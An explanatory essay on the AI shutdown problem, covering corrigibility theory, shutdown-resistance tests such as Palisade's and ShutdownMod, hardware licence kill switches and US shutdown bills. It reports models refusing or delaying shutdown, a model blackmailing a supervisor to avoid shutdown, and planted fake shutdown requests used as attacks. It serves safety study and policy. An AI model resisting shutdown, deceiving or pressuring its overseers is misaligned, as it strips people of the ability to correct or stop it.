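In *Corrigibility* (2015), Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues call a system "corrigible" if it cooperates with attempts to correct it. Such a system lets its programmers change it or switch it off, and doesn't deceive or manipulate them. It also repairs or reports broken safety measures, and ensures that any new system it builds is corrigible too.

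They studied a simplified agent with a shutdown button. The agent gives each outcome a score and chooses the action with the highest average score. Suppose it scores 10 for finishing its work, and *c* for shutting down if someone presses the button, which has a 50% chance of happening. By giving up 1 point of its work, the agent can deceive its programmers and reduce that chance to 10%. The average scores are

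leave the button alone: 0.5 × 10 + 0.5*c* = 5 + 0.5*c*,

deceive the programmers: 0.9 × 9 + 0.1*c* = 8.1 + 0.1*c*.

Deception scores higher whenever *c* is below 7.75. Raising *c* too far gives the agent a reason to get the button pressed. If *c* is above 10.25, the agent would give up 1 point to raise the chance of a press to 90%. Soares and colleagues proved general versions of both results. They consider an agent that wants the button pressed dangerous too, because if it can't reach the button itself, it might do something harmful to make people press it.

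Between the two values, the agent leaves the button alone. But the cheaper manipulation becomes, the closer *c* has to be to 10. A technique called utility indifference, from the researcher Stuart Armstrong, keeps the agent balanced by adding a correction to the shutdown score:

*f*(*a*) = E[work score | no press, *a*] − E[shutdown score | press, *a*],

where *a* is the agent's action and E means the average. The agent then expects the same total whether or not anyone presses the button, so it won't give up anything to change the chance.

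Soares and colleagues found two flaws in this. First, the agent won't give up anything to keep the button working. If it writes software for construction machines, it will leave out their shutdown function whenever that saves even a little work. Second, the agent can gain by pressing its own button after bad luck. Suppose it scores 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails, an average of 5. It could build an arm that presses the button on tails. The button would then stay unpressed only after heads, so the formula would give the agent 10 whichever way the coin lands.

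### Interruptions during learning

Shutdowns can also change what a system learns in ways its owner doesn't want. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong) describes a robot that earns 0.6 points for sorting boxes inside a warehouse and 1 point for carrying a box in from outside. It rains half the time, and when the robot is out in the rain, a person has to switch it off and carry it indoors, so it earns nothing. Outdoor work therefore averages 0.5 points, ignoring the time the robot spends going out, and the robot learns to stay inside even though its owner values the outdoor work more. A robot might also learn to disable the button used to interrupt it.

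Whether this happens depends on how the robot learns. Q-learning and Sarsa, two standard methods, estimate how many points each action will lead to. After each step, Q-learning updates its estimate using the best action available next, while Sarsa uses the action the robot takes next. Suppose the best next action is worth 1 point, but half the time a person forces the robot to stop, which is worth 0. Q-learning still counts the next step as worth 1, whereas Sarsa counts it as 0.5 on average.

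Orseau and Armstrong proved that Q-learning eventually acts as if nobody will interrupt it again, and that Sarsa does the same after a small change. Both proofs assume that interruptions leave the agent enough chances to explore. Orseau and Armstrong weren't sure whether some other methods, such as policy search, could be fixed as easily. Developers commonly train language models with policy-search methods, so the proofs don't settle the question for those models.

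### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suggested making the agent uncertain about what people want. In their game, a robot with this uncertainty tries to do what is best for a person. It can act at once, switch itself off, or propose an action and wait while the person decides whether to switch it off.

Suppose the action is worth +10 with probability 0.8 and −20 with probability 0.2, and switching off is worth 0. Acting at once is worth

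0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4.

A person who judges perfectly will allow the action when it is good and stop it when it is bad. Waiting for that person is worth 0.8 × 10 = 8, so the robot has a reason to leave its switch alone. If the person makes the wrong choice at rate *e*, waiting is worth

0.8 × 10(1 − *e*) − 0.2 × 20*e* = 8 − 12*e*.

This is less than 4 when *e* exceeds 1/3, so the robot then does better to bypass the person. If the robot were 99% sure that its action was good, acting would be worth 9.7 and waiting 9.9 − 10.1*e*. It would then bypass anyone who was wrong more than about 2% of the time, so an overconfident robot is hard to correct.

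A fixed error rate is a simplification, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead assumed that people make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) covers any pattern of beliefs and mistakes, and finds that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics.

A robot should sometimes ignore a person who tries to switch it off. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch. They also identify two difficulties with their approach. A robot that is more uncertain than the evidence justifies will be less useful. And if the robot has another way to learn what people want, it may disable the switch, learn what they want that way, and then decide for itself.

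Soares and colleagues had already raised a more basic objection to relying on uncertainty. Suppose designers tell an agent to maximise people's inner satisfaction but leave it uncertain how to do so. The agent might investigate whether opiates or stimulants work better, but it would still resist anyone who tried to stop it from drugging people, because it has no doubt about the instruction itself.

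### How strong is the theoretical case?

*The Shutdown Problem* (Thornley, 2024) proves that agents meeting some harmless-looking conditions will often try to get their shutdown button pressed or keep it from being pressed, even when that means giving up something else they value. One condition is that the agent cares only about the results of its actions, and not about whether it has tampered with the button.

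Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, objects that a request to shut down changes the agent's situation. The request is evidence that carrying on could cause harm, and it gives an agent that respects people's wishes a further reason to obey. He compares this to his dog, which wants to eat something disgusting but drops it when told to. The comparison is fair, but the objection assumes an agent that cares what people want. Developers would have to train the agent to care, just as dogs learn to drop things when told to.

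Thorstad also discusses a result by Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar. They assume that training determines an agent's goals only in situations it has already met, and that every goal consistent with its training is equally likely. Under these assumptions, an agent that cares enough about the future has at most about a 10% chance of favouring shutdown in a new situation that offers one way to shut down and nine alternatives it can keep returning to. Thorstad replies that real models generalise from their training, so a model that has learned not to steal a garden snake is unlikely to steal an albino one. Models do generalise this way for many kinds of behaviour, but in tests they have been less consistent about shutdown.

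### What happens when people ask models to stop?

The best-known test of whether models resist shutdown comes from Palisade Research. Thorstad describes how Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave 13 models a series of maths problems and, partway through, told each model that asking for the next problem would shut it down. They counted a model as resisting if it still managed to answer later problems. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted between 88% and 95% of the time.

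Clearly telling the models to comply with shutdown reduced how often they resisted it to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate was still 67% when it was told that shutdown should go ahead even if it interrupted the task. The rate fell to 2% when it was told that shutdown took priority over every other instruction.

Palisade has also tested a robot. *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (2026) reports that it showed some resistance to shutdown in December 2025.

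*ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) reports a newer test that covers more kinds of work. The researchers inserted a shutdown request into records of coding agents at work and recorded what each of seven models did next. They used 150 tasks or work sessions, six wordings of the request and ten positions for it, for a total of 63,000 tests across the seven models. The models could ask the test program to check whether the request carried the trusted operator's signature. The researchers counted a model as non-compliant if it refused, asked for a delay or continued working.

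Models failed to comply in 0.8% of tests on SWE-bench Verified, a set of software repair tasks, and in 3.6% on Terminal-Bench 2, a set of command-line tasks. In recorded sessions with real developers, the rate was 1.4%. Individual models' rates varied widely. Qwen 3.8 27B, an open-weight model, failed to comply in 0.9% of the software repair tests but in 11.7% of the command-line tests.

Biyani and colleagues had earlier run the same requests without any signature check. They also hid shutdown requests in files and query results that the models read during their work. Someone who attacks a company might plant such a request, so here the model should carry on. The table shows the results on the command-line tasks:

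| Model | Didn't comply, signature check available | Didn't comply, no check | Stopped for a planted request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

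Refusing to stop isn't always a fault. Without a check, Claude Fable 5 often ignored genuine requests, but it also ignored nearly all the planted ones. With a check, it obeyed every genuine request in these tasks. Gemini 3.1 Pro usually obeyed both kinds, so an attacker could have stopped it easily. The runs without a check used only one position per task and wording, so the two columns aren't perfectly comparable, but most of the differences are large.

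Checking that a request was genuine didn't fully solve the problem. In the sessions with real developers, 60.8% of the non-compliant answers came after the program had confirmed the request. Some of these may be mistakes in how the model answered, since in 18.5% of the non-compliant answers in those sessions, it agreed to stop but chose the option for a delay. All these figures describe a model's immediate reply, not whether it could have prevented a real shutdown.

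### Self-preservation or an unfinished task?

A model that keeps working after a request to stop might be protecting itself, or it might be trying to finish the job it was given. Self-protection would be more worrying because it could appear in any task and persist despite clear instructions.

Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity* examined Gemini 2.5 Pro's reasoning in Palisade's test. The team concluded that the model was misguidedly trying to complete what it took to be its main goal. The resistance disappeared when they made clear that shutdown had priority. According to Thorstad, it also disappeared in three models when the team told them that they would be wiped and replaced by a more capable system, which a model trying to preserve itself should have resisted more strongly.

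Biyani and colleagues' results mostly fit the same explanation. On the command-line tasks, 38.6% of non-compliant answers described the request as suspicious, and 22.0% put the task first. On the software repairs, more than half of the non-compliant answers gave no reason. When one version of the request warned that the model had nearly used up its budget and had to stop, Kimi K3 replied, "I need to quickly apply the fix before running out of budget". DeepSeek's non-compliance rate on the software repairs rose from 1.6% near the start of the work to 6.1% near the end.

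A model's stated reason may not be the real cause of its behaviour, so this evidence can't rule out self-preservation. *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (2026) similarly says that when a small model has to choose between "keep" and "stop", choosing "keep" doesn't show that it has a motive to survive. It also cites a study by Potter and colleagues in which models acted to preserve another model, which a drive to finish their own task doesn't obviously explain.

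An agent that keeps moving money when someone tries to stop it does the same damage whether it is trying to finish its task or to survive. The cause matters more when choosing a remedy. Clearer instructions may be enough for a model that misunderstood its priorities, but they would be a weak defence against one trying to preserve itself.

Thorstad thinks the evidence is too weak to show that future systems would resist shutdown in a catastrophe. Palisade used a single harmless task, and most of the 13 models caused little concern. He is right that a maths test can't establish how future systems would act in a catastrophe, but it does show that developers can't assume a model will stop just because it can follow instructions.

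### What hardware changes

All these tests relied on the model to comply. When a chip's licence expires, the model stops whether or not it would comply with a shutdown, as long as it can't reach the circuit, the signing keys or the monitor. In Palisade's test, an expired chip licence would have stopped Grok 4 as reliably as GPT-5.

In the game, hardware takes away the robot's option to bypass the person. This makes the average result worse when the person is a poor judge. If the person is wrong half the time, for example, waiting is worth 2 and acting at once is worth 4. Most people would probably accept that loss, because the 4 depends on the robot's own estimate of how good its action is, and a faulty robot may be wrong about that.

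Even with a hardware switch, a model can influence the people who decide whether to use it. In an experiment that Thorstad recounts, Anthropic's Claude 4 had access to fictional emails revealing that a supervisor planned to shut it down and was having an affair. The model threatened to reveal the affair unless the supervisor cancelled the shutdown. A switch in the chip would have made no difference if the supervisor had given in.

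Deception could be harder to notice than blackmail. An operator who has to decide whether to renew a licence might rely on the model's own report of its work. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose people notice a problem 90% of the time, then decide to stop the model 50% of the time, and the switch works 99% of the time. The chance of a successful shutdown is

0.9 × 0.5 × 0.99 ≈ 45%.

A perfect switch would raise this chance by less than half a percentage point. If an honest model gave people the information they needed to make the right decision 90% of the time, the chance would rise to about 80%.

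Soares and colleagues go further and argue against relying on restraint at all. They think it unwise to build a system that would resist its makers if it could, just as a designer shouldn't try to stop a toaster from burning bread by adding a cooling element that competes with the heating coil. A system more intelligent than its makers might find a way around limits that looked secure, and they consider a program that searches for such ways dangerous even if everyone expects the search to fail.

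This argument is a good reason not to substitute hardware for training, but a weaker reason to leave the hardware out. Nobody can yet confirm that a model has no tendency to resist shutdown, and a switch offers some protection if training has failed unnoticed.

Training is also useful after someone has decided to stop the model. A chip can cut off a model's output at once, but it can't make a half-finished job safe. Soares and colleagues ask what an agent in charge of heavy machinery should do when told to shut down, since stopping every machine immediately could endanger people nearby. Orseau and Armstrong suggest that an agent with advance notice of an interruption should prepare so that its tasks suffer as little as possible. An operator could therefore ask a well-trained model to stop, give it a short time to finish safely, and use the hardware switch if it didn't comply. The limit should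 be short because "nearly finished" is one of the excuses models gave in the tests.

### Training a model to accept shutdown

Ordinary training doesn't necessarily produce a model that accepts shutdown. *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* cites a 2023 study by Perez and colleagues, who gave models questionnaires about their preferences. Models with more training on human feedback expressed a stronger preference for avoiding shutdown.

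Elliott Thornley and several colleagues have tried to train acceptance directly. They want an agent that has no preference between a short run and a long one, but still does its best within whatever time it has. Such an agent would have no reason to delay its shutdown. Thorstad describes their measure of this, called neutrality:

neutrality = −Σ *p*ₗ log₂ *p*ₗ,

where *p*ₗ is the probability that the agent's choices lead to a run of length *l*. If it chooses a short run and a long run equally often, neutrality is 1, the highest possible value for two lengths. If it chooses the long run 90% of the time, neutrality is about 0.47.

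The researchers tested a training method called DReST in gridworlds, simple games in which an agent moves between squares, collects coins and can press a button that postpones the end of the game. DReST gives the agent a smaller reward for a run if it has often chosen runs of that length before. A second measure, usefulness, compares the coins the agent collects with the most it could have collected in a run of the same length. Agents trained with DReST scored close to the maximum on both measures.

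Thorstad argues that a neutral agent gives up a lot. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agent can collect one coin in a short game and nine in a long one, and can press a button to get the long game. An ordinary agent would press the button and collect nine. A neutral agent would press it half the time and collect five on average. It would still get a perfect usefulness score, because it collected as many coins as possible in each length of game. If the long game offered 99 coins, the neutral agent would still press the button only half the time, and would average 50. Thornley's group acknowledges that its measure of usefulness differs from the ordinary meaning of the word.

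An agent whose work often benefits from more time would lose a lot by being neutral about when its licence expires. A hardware switch might make some of that loss unnecessary, since an agent that can't affect the expiry date has less need to be neutral about it. But the agent could still try to persuade someone to renew the licence, and neutrality would remove its reason to do that.

Another weakness, shared by all trained behaviour, is that someone with the weights could probably remove the behaviour this method trains by fine-tuning the model. Gridworld agents also don't hold conversations with their operators, so success in a gridworld is weak evidence about whether a language model would be honest while someone was deciding whether to stop it.

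### Combining the two layers

Safety engineers have long worked with systems that combine software and hardware safeguards. The Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine from the 1980s, is a well-known example of the danger of removing the hardware safeguards. An earlier model, the Therac-20, had independent circuits and mechanical interlocks that stopped the treatment if the machine was in an unsafe state. In the Therac-25, the manufacturer, Atomic Energy of Canada Limited, relied on software for much of this protection. Between June 1985 and January 1987, the machine gave massive overdoses to six patients, some of whom died.

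Nancy Leveson and Clark Turner, who investigated the Therac-25 accidents, reported that the software of the older Therac-20 contained one of the same faults. On the Therac-20, the fault blew fuses but didn't harm patients. The hardware interlocks had therefore protected patients but also hidden the need to repair the software.

AI developers might leave out a hardware switch because their model had passed its shutdown tests, or put less effort into training because the switch had always worked. They could avoid the second mistake by recording each time the hardware had to stop a model that should have stopped when asked, and treating it as a fault in the training.

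Two safeguards give the most protection when they fail for different reasons. The chance that both fail is

P(both fail) = P(training fails) × P(hardware fails, given that training has failed).

Suppose, for illustration, that training fails with probability 0.1 and that the hardware fails with probability 0.01 in tests on well-behaved models. If the failures are independent, the probability that both fail is 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001, or one in 1,000. But if the hardware fails in 20% of the cases where training has failed, the probability that both fail is 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02, or one in 50.

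The tests would also have given a false picture of the hardware. Its overall failure rate would be

0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.029,

nearly three times the measured rate, because the tests left out the models most likely to defeat it.

In what engineers call a common-cause failure, one cause disables several safeguards, as when a flood stops both a pump and its backup. At an AI company, training and the hardware switch could fail together in several ways. A model that deceived its trainers might also deceive the people who renew its licence. A company in a hurry might cut short both its safety training and its checks on the signing keys. If the model had helped write the software that issues licences, a flaw in its training could lead to a flaw in the switch.

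Using separate teams and separately written software would make the training and the switch less likely to fail for the same reason. Developers should also test each layer on its own. They could test the model's response to shutdown requests in a simulation that appears to have no hardware switch, and test the switch against a model they have trained to resist shutdown.

Better training would reduce the risk even if the two layers couldn't be made fully independent. In the example, halving the failure rate of training from 0.1 to 0.05 would cut the joint risk from 0.02 to 0.01. Halving the hardware's failure rate when training fails, from 20% to 10%, would have the same effect, but it might require new chips.

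## Who would hold the switch, and what do laws and chipmakers provide today?

Whoever controls the key that signs chip licences can stop every chip that needs a licence by refusing to sign. Nobody has that power over AI accelerators today, because none in commercial use stops when a licence runs out. NVIDIA's tool for reporting where its chips are doesn't put a switch in them, and neither would the main shutdown bill before Congress, which would require companies to be able to stop their own services.

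### Theft, loss and misuse of the key

The damage a thief could do with a stolen signing key depends on the type of switch. A dead-man's switch uses the key to sign permission to run, so a thief could keep smuggled chips working but couldn't use it to stop anyone else's. If the key instead signs a kill signal, the thief could shut down every chip that accepts it, including those that hospitals and banks rely on.

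The effect of losing a signing key depends on whether chips need a licence to keep running or a signal to stop. Suppose a million chips work continuously on seven-day licences, with renewals spread evenly over the week. If the authority loses its only signing key, about 143,000 chips stop each day, and all have stopped after a week. If the chips instead stop only when they receive a signed kill signal, losing the key leaves them running, and nobody can send the signal.

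The rightful holder could also misuse the key. Because owners request licences for their own chips, an authority could refuse one company, or every company in one country, and license the rest. The chips would stop working whether it refused in order to stop a dangerous model, win a trade dispute or punish a critic.

A chipmaker would be a convenient holder of the switch, since it already signs its chips' firmware, but companies can be pressured from outside. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) recount in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned in November 2026 after the board began investigating reports that a foreign intelligence agency had targeted him. The board said it didn't intend to bring him back, then reinstated him after President Trump and Vice President Vance pressed the directors. No signing key was involved, but a government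 that can influence a company's choice of chief executive might also influence its decision about a licence.

### Requiring several signatures

The quorum that Petrie proposes as a remedy for stolen keys could use a threshold signature. In a group of five where any three can sign, it works like this:

1. A computer splits the private key into five shares and gives one to each holder.
2. A chip's owner sends the chip's nonce to all five holders.
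3. Each holder who approves makes a partial signature with their own share.
4. Software combines any three partial signatures into one complete signature.
5. The chip checks the complete signature against its public key, just as it would check one from a single signer.

A thief who steals two shares can't sign anything, and the group can still sign if it loses two. Let *n* be the number of holders, *m* the number of signatures needed and *p* the chance that thieves steal a given holder's share within a year. If the thefts are independent, the chance that thieves get enough shares to sign is

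Σ C(*n*, *k*) *p*ᵏ(1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, added up from *k* = *m* to *k* = *n*,

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* holders out of *n*. The table uses an invented figure of 5% for *p*, and assumes that each holder also has a 5% chance of losing their share.

| Signatures needed | Chance that thieves can sign | Chance that nobody can sign | Refusals needed to block a licence |
|---|---|---|---|
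| 1 of 1 | 5% | 5% | 1 |
| 1 of 5 | 23% | 0.00003% | 5 |
| 3 of 5 | 0.12% | 0.12% | 3 |
| 5 of 5 | 0.00003% | 23% | 1 |

Requiring all five signatures gives the best protection against theft, but it also gives each holder a kill switch. If *m* of *n* holders must sign a licence, any *n* − *m* + 1 of them can block it, so each additional signature required reduces the number of holders needed to block a licence by one. If two rival governments both had to sign, either could stop the other's chips.

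The figures are also too optimistic if the holders aren't independent. Five agencies of one government might store their shares on the same kind of computer, with the same flaw, and a president might be able to give orders to all five.

### The dispute over foreign control

Supporters of controls built into chips want governments to keep some power over chips after they are sold. An ordinary export permit does little once a smuggler has moved the chip. If chips needed an expiring licence to run, the United States could cut off a buyer who passed them to someone else, and might be willing to sell to more countries. But the buyer would depend on the United States to keep its data centres running.

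China objected to this kind of control before any chip had it. In July 2025, its internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, summoned NVIDIA to explain alleged backdoor risks in the H20, which NVIDIA had designed for the Chinese market. Days later, NVIDIA published its statement against kill switches. The company had a commercial reason to reassure Chinese customers, but its security argument still deserves an answer, because a single key for millions of chips would be a very valuable target for spies and saboteurs.

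A shared quorum could meet some of a buyer's concerns. Suppose each licence needs signatures from the holders of three out of five shares. If the United States holds three shares, it can issue or block any licence alone, so giving the other two to the buyer's government gives that government no control. If each government holds two and a neutral body holds the fifth, neither government can issue or block a licence alone, and the neutral body decides when they disagree. Both governments would have to trust that body, and finding one might be hard for the United States and China.

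Buyers could also choose chips from another country. Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026), an opinion piece by a former congressman, compares the current proposals with a 1998 law he voted for, which put commercial satellites under the same export rules as missiles. Foreign manufacturers responded by building satellites without American parts and advertising them as free of those rules. He fears the same will happen with AI chips, and notes that Huawei shipped 572,000 AI accelerators in China in the first half of 2026, up from more than 300,000 a year earlier.

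The satellite case is a reasonable warning, but the Huawei figures are weaker evidence against on-chip controls. Chinese companies already had good reason to buy Huawei's chips, because the United States had restricted sales of the best American ones. A remote off switch would probably deter foreign buyers more than a location check, which can't stop their work.

### What NVIDIA's tool can do

The location check already exists. On 30 November 2026, NVIDIA announced that it would require Fleet Intelligence, a tool it introduced in 2025, for "neocloud" providers outside the United States, which mostly rent out accelerators to AI developers. The tool lets these providers verify the identity and location of their chips for audits by the US Commerce Department. According to TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Makes GPU Location Checks Mandatory for Non-US AI Cloud Providers*, the tool is software and had been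 largely optional.

NVIDIA's announcement describes no way for Fleet Intelligence to disable a chip, which fits the company's position that it accepts monitoring software but not kill switches. If a provider required to run the software refused, NVIDIA could presumably decline to sell it more chips, but the chips it already had would keep working.

Fleet Intelligence covers more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs, a small share of the total. The new requirement will increase that share, but it doesn't apply to American cloud companies, which own much of the world's AI computing power.

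A chip's location also doesn't reveal who is using it. Lau and colleagues describe a loophole that let Chinese developers rent restricted chips in overseas data centres. A location check would have found those chips where they were supposed to be. The Commerce Department addressed the loophole with a separate rule, which took effect on 19 November and relies on legal licences that the chips don't check. TechPowerUp explains that companies now need a licence to ship advanced accelerators to any data centre that supplies large amounts of computing to firms in countries that can't buy the chips.

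### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act, a bill before Congress, would require some form of tracking for advanced chips sent abroad. The version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026 would give the Commerce Department one year after enactment to require a "chip security mechanism" that shows whether someone has illegally diverted a chip (quoted in Rehman, 2026, *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*).

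The mechanism could be software, firmware, hardware or physical security. The Commerce Department could therefore meet the requirement with periodic inspections of the buyer's site, without any change to the chips. Rehman, who has no legal background, reasonably argues that inspections should be random, because an owner who knows the schedule can move the evidence. Rehman also considers a year too long to wait.

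The industry has given mixed signals about whether tracking is feasible. In March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include NVIDIA, called the mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor of the bill, said NVIDIA's representatives had told him privately that they could track the chips. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that they never put this in writing and that NVIDIA didn't respond to requests for comment. Fleet Intelligence makes Foster's account more believable, since NVIDIA now requires some customers to use a location check. This doesn't show whether the check would stop a determined smuggler.

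Supporters want to attach the bill to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill, which almost always passes. House leaders of both parties favour adding chip restrictions to it. On 3 December, Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) relayed a Politico report that the chair of the Senate Banking Committee had also backed a group of chip bills. In Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026), the head of an AI safety advocacy group put the chance that at least a couple of the measures would pass at as much as 65%. His estimate covered several bills, so the chance for this one may be lower.

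The Chip Security Act would help officials find a diverted chip, but its tracking requirement wouldn't shut the chip down. Foster has also planned a bill that would require chips to have a valid licence to operate, which is much closer to Petrie's design. The two systems could share technology, because a chip that regularly proves its location over the internet needs a protected key and a connection to a trusted server, and a chip that collects licences online needs a similar connection. Building the tracking system could therefore make a later shutdown system cheaper, which would benefit supporters of on-chip controls and give critics a reason to oppose tracking too.

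### Stopping a model by legal order

A government can shut off an AI service without a switch in the chip if the developer will obey an order. In June 2026, Anthropic suspended its Fable 5 model because of a legal order. Suspending the service was enough to cut off users because Anthropic keeps its models' weights private. The same order would have achieved much less against an open-weight model.

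The AI Kill Switch Act, now before the U.S. Congress, would make sure that large developers can carry out shutdown orders. DW's *US floats AI 'kill switch' to stop rogue AI models* (2026) reported calls for a U.S. government kill switch, but the bill would not give officials a switch they could operate themselves. Anadolu notes that the Department of Homeland Security would get no direct access to a developer's servers.

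The bill would apply to an AI system if the computing power used to develop it would cost more than $100 million at US cloud prices, and if the company offered the system to others, for example through a hosted service, and earned at least $500 million from the technology in the previous calendar year. If the department counted each model separately, a new one could escape the rules until the year after it first earned $500 million in a calendar year. The department could close such gaps when it updates both definitions, which it would have to do within 90 days of the bill becoming law and every year after that.

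Companies would have to be able to suspend particular accounts as well as shut a model down. The department would also have to consider milder measures proportionate to the danger, such as slowing the model, reducing its computing power, disabling one of its abilities, or moving services to a backup or an earlier version.

An emergency order would work as follows:

1. The Secretary of Homeland Security determines that a "covered incident" has occurred, after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence.
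2. The Secretary orders the company to take action in proportion to the incident.
3. The company acts as soon as practicable. It keeps the model's weights and operating records, notifies users where it can, and confirms that it has finished.
4. The department checks the company's work through an audit, operating data, an inspection or another forensic review.

The company could ask the Secretary to reconsider within 48 hours. The Secretary would then have five days to answer, and silence would count as a refusal. The order would stay in force in the meantime, so a mistaken shutdown could last a week before the department had to correct it. The company could also appeal to a federal appeals court within 60 days. The Secretary would have to consult the other two officials but would not need their agreement. The Secretary could therefore act faster than a quorum could, but there would be little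 protection against misuse.

Defying an emergency order could cost a company up to $20 million a day, and other violations up to $2 million. The larger fine would strongly deter a company that earned $500 million a year from its model, or about $1.4 million a day. A company that earned $50 billion a year, or about $137 million a day, could pay the fine with about 15% of its daily earnings. However, the department could also ask the Attorney General to take the company to court.

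### Does the bill require anything in the chip?

The bill requires a "technical capability" and leaves the details to the department's rules. The word "hardware" appears only in the definition of an AI system. A company could comply with ordinary software that stops its servers from passing requests to the model. It could also use a throttle in the chip to slow the model, or signed reports from the chips to confirm a shutdown, but the bill wouldn't require either.

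The bill would therefore constrain companies that run their own models as a service. It wouldn't cover thieves or most people who run an open-weight model, because they don't earn $500 million from the model. That could change, because the department would have to consider how developers make their weights available when it updated the definitions.

An order would also have to wait for an incident. Four kinds count:

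- Someone or something sabotages a lawful instruction to shut the system down.
- The system hides an ability, intention or action from a monitor or a shutdown mechanism.
- The system does something its developer or operator didn't intend, and this kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage.
- The system pursues a goal that its developer or operator didn't intend, for example by getting access to its own weights without permission.

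Three of the four don't require any harm, so the department could sometimes act early. But discovering that a model could help someone build a weapon wouldn't be an incident by itself.

None of these events counts if it happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing". This exclusion makes sense because developers test whether their models resist shutdown, and they might test less if every bad result could lead to a federal order. But it may also cover the attack on Hugging Face. Broadband Breakfast points out that the breach began inside a test, with a model that OpenAI hadn't released, while the bill covers systems that a company offers to others.

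Lawyers could argue about that case. The bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, and an attack on another company's computers is hardly controlled. But the bill doesn't define "other structured testing", which could include almost any planned evaluation. The wording may fit the case badly because it was written before the breach was public. Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the bill two days after OpenAI announced its part in the attack, but the text on Lieu's website is dated 13 July, three days before Hugging Face disclosed the breach. A clearer version could exclude events only while they stay inside the test environment.

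Lieu wants Congress to pass the bill before its term ends in January 2027. Otherwise, he will have to reintroduce it. His position will be stronger then, because House Democrats have elected him chair of their caucus and their party won majorities in both chambers in November.

### Who else might give the order?

Senator John Kennedy's AI Emergency Button Act would let the companies decide whether to use the switch. Kennedy argued that any advanced model sold in the United States must have a kill switch. On 16 September 2026, he asked the Senate to fast-track the bill, a request that any one senator could block. News' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026) reports that Senator Rand Paul blocked it. Paul asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software that analyses prescriptions, and proposed a committee to study the risks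 first. Kennedy replied that another study could cause further delay.

Paul raises a real problem with a broad mandate, and the thresholds in Lieu's bill are one way to address it. Kennedy's approach has a different weakness, because a company that loses money with every hour of downtime has a reason to delay a shutdown. In June, OpenAI's staff let a test continue after an alert because they judged it safe.

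The FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a company's AI development if the company's actions posed an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). Because the Secretary's power would extend to development as well as finished products, it could cover a model still in testing, which Lieu's bill might miss. Representative Lori Trahan, one of the two main sponsors, was rewriting the bill in November. Lau and colleagues report that she may go ahead without her Republican co-author.

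California may act sooner. Al Bayan's *كاليفورنيا تتحرك لانتزاع زر إيقاف الذكاء الاصطناعي من الشركات* describes a state report, presented by Governor Gavin Newsom, that recommends giving officials the power to order a shutdown when a model poses an imminent catastrophic threat. The developer would have to respond first, and the state would step in if the developer couldn't or wouldn't. As in Lieu's bill, an order would stay in force during an appeal. The governor-elect, Xavier Becerra, has said he intends to work with the legislature to turn the recommendations into law.

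The California plan would require more preparation than the federal bill. Developers would have to work out with their cloud providers how to stop training, disable agents and restrict access. Independent experts would regularly test these procedures and check whether a model could resist shutdown or copy parts of itself to other servers. Companies would have 48 hours to report a serious incident, or 24 if a catastrophe were imminent, instead of the current 15 days.

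A shutdown procedure that nobody has tried may fail when someone needs it, and a law can't fix that by requiring a "capability" on paper. Regular tests would address this weakness, but only for systems that the developer and its cloud providers control. According to the state's report, models already running on independent servers would be hard to disable.
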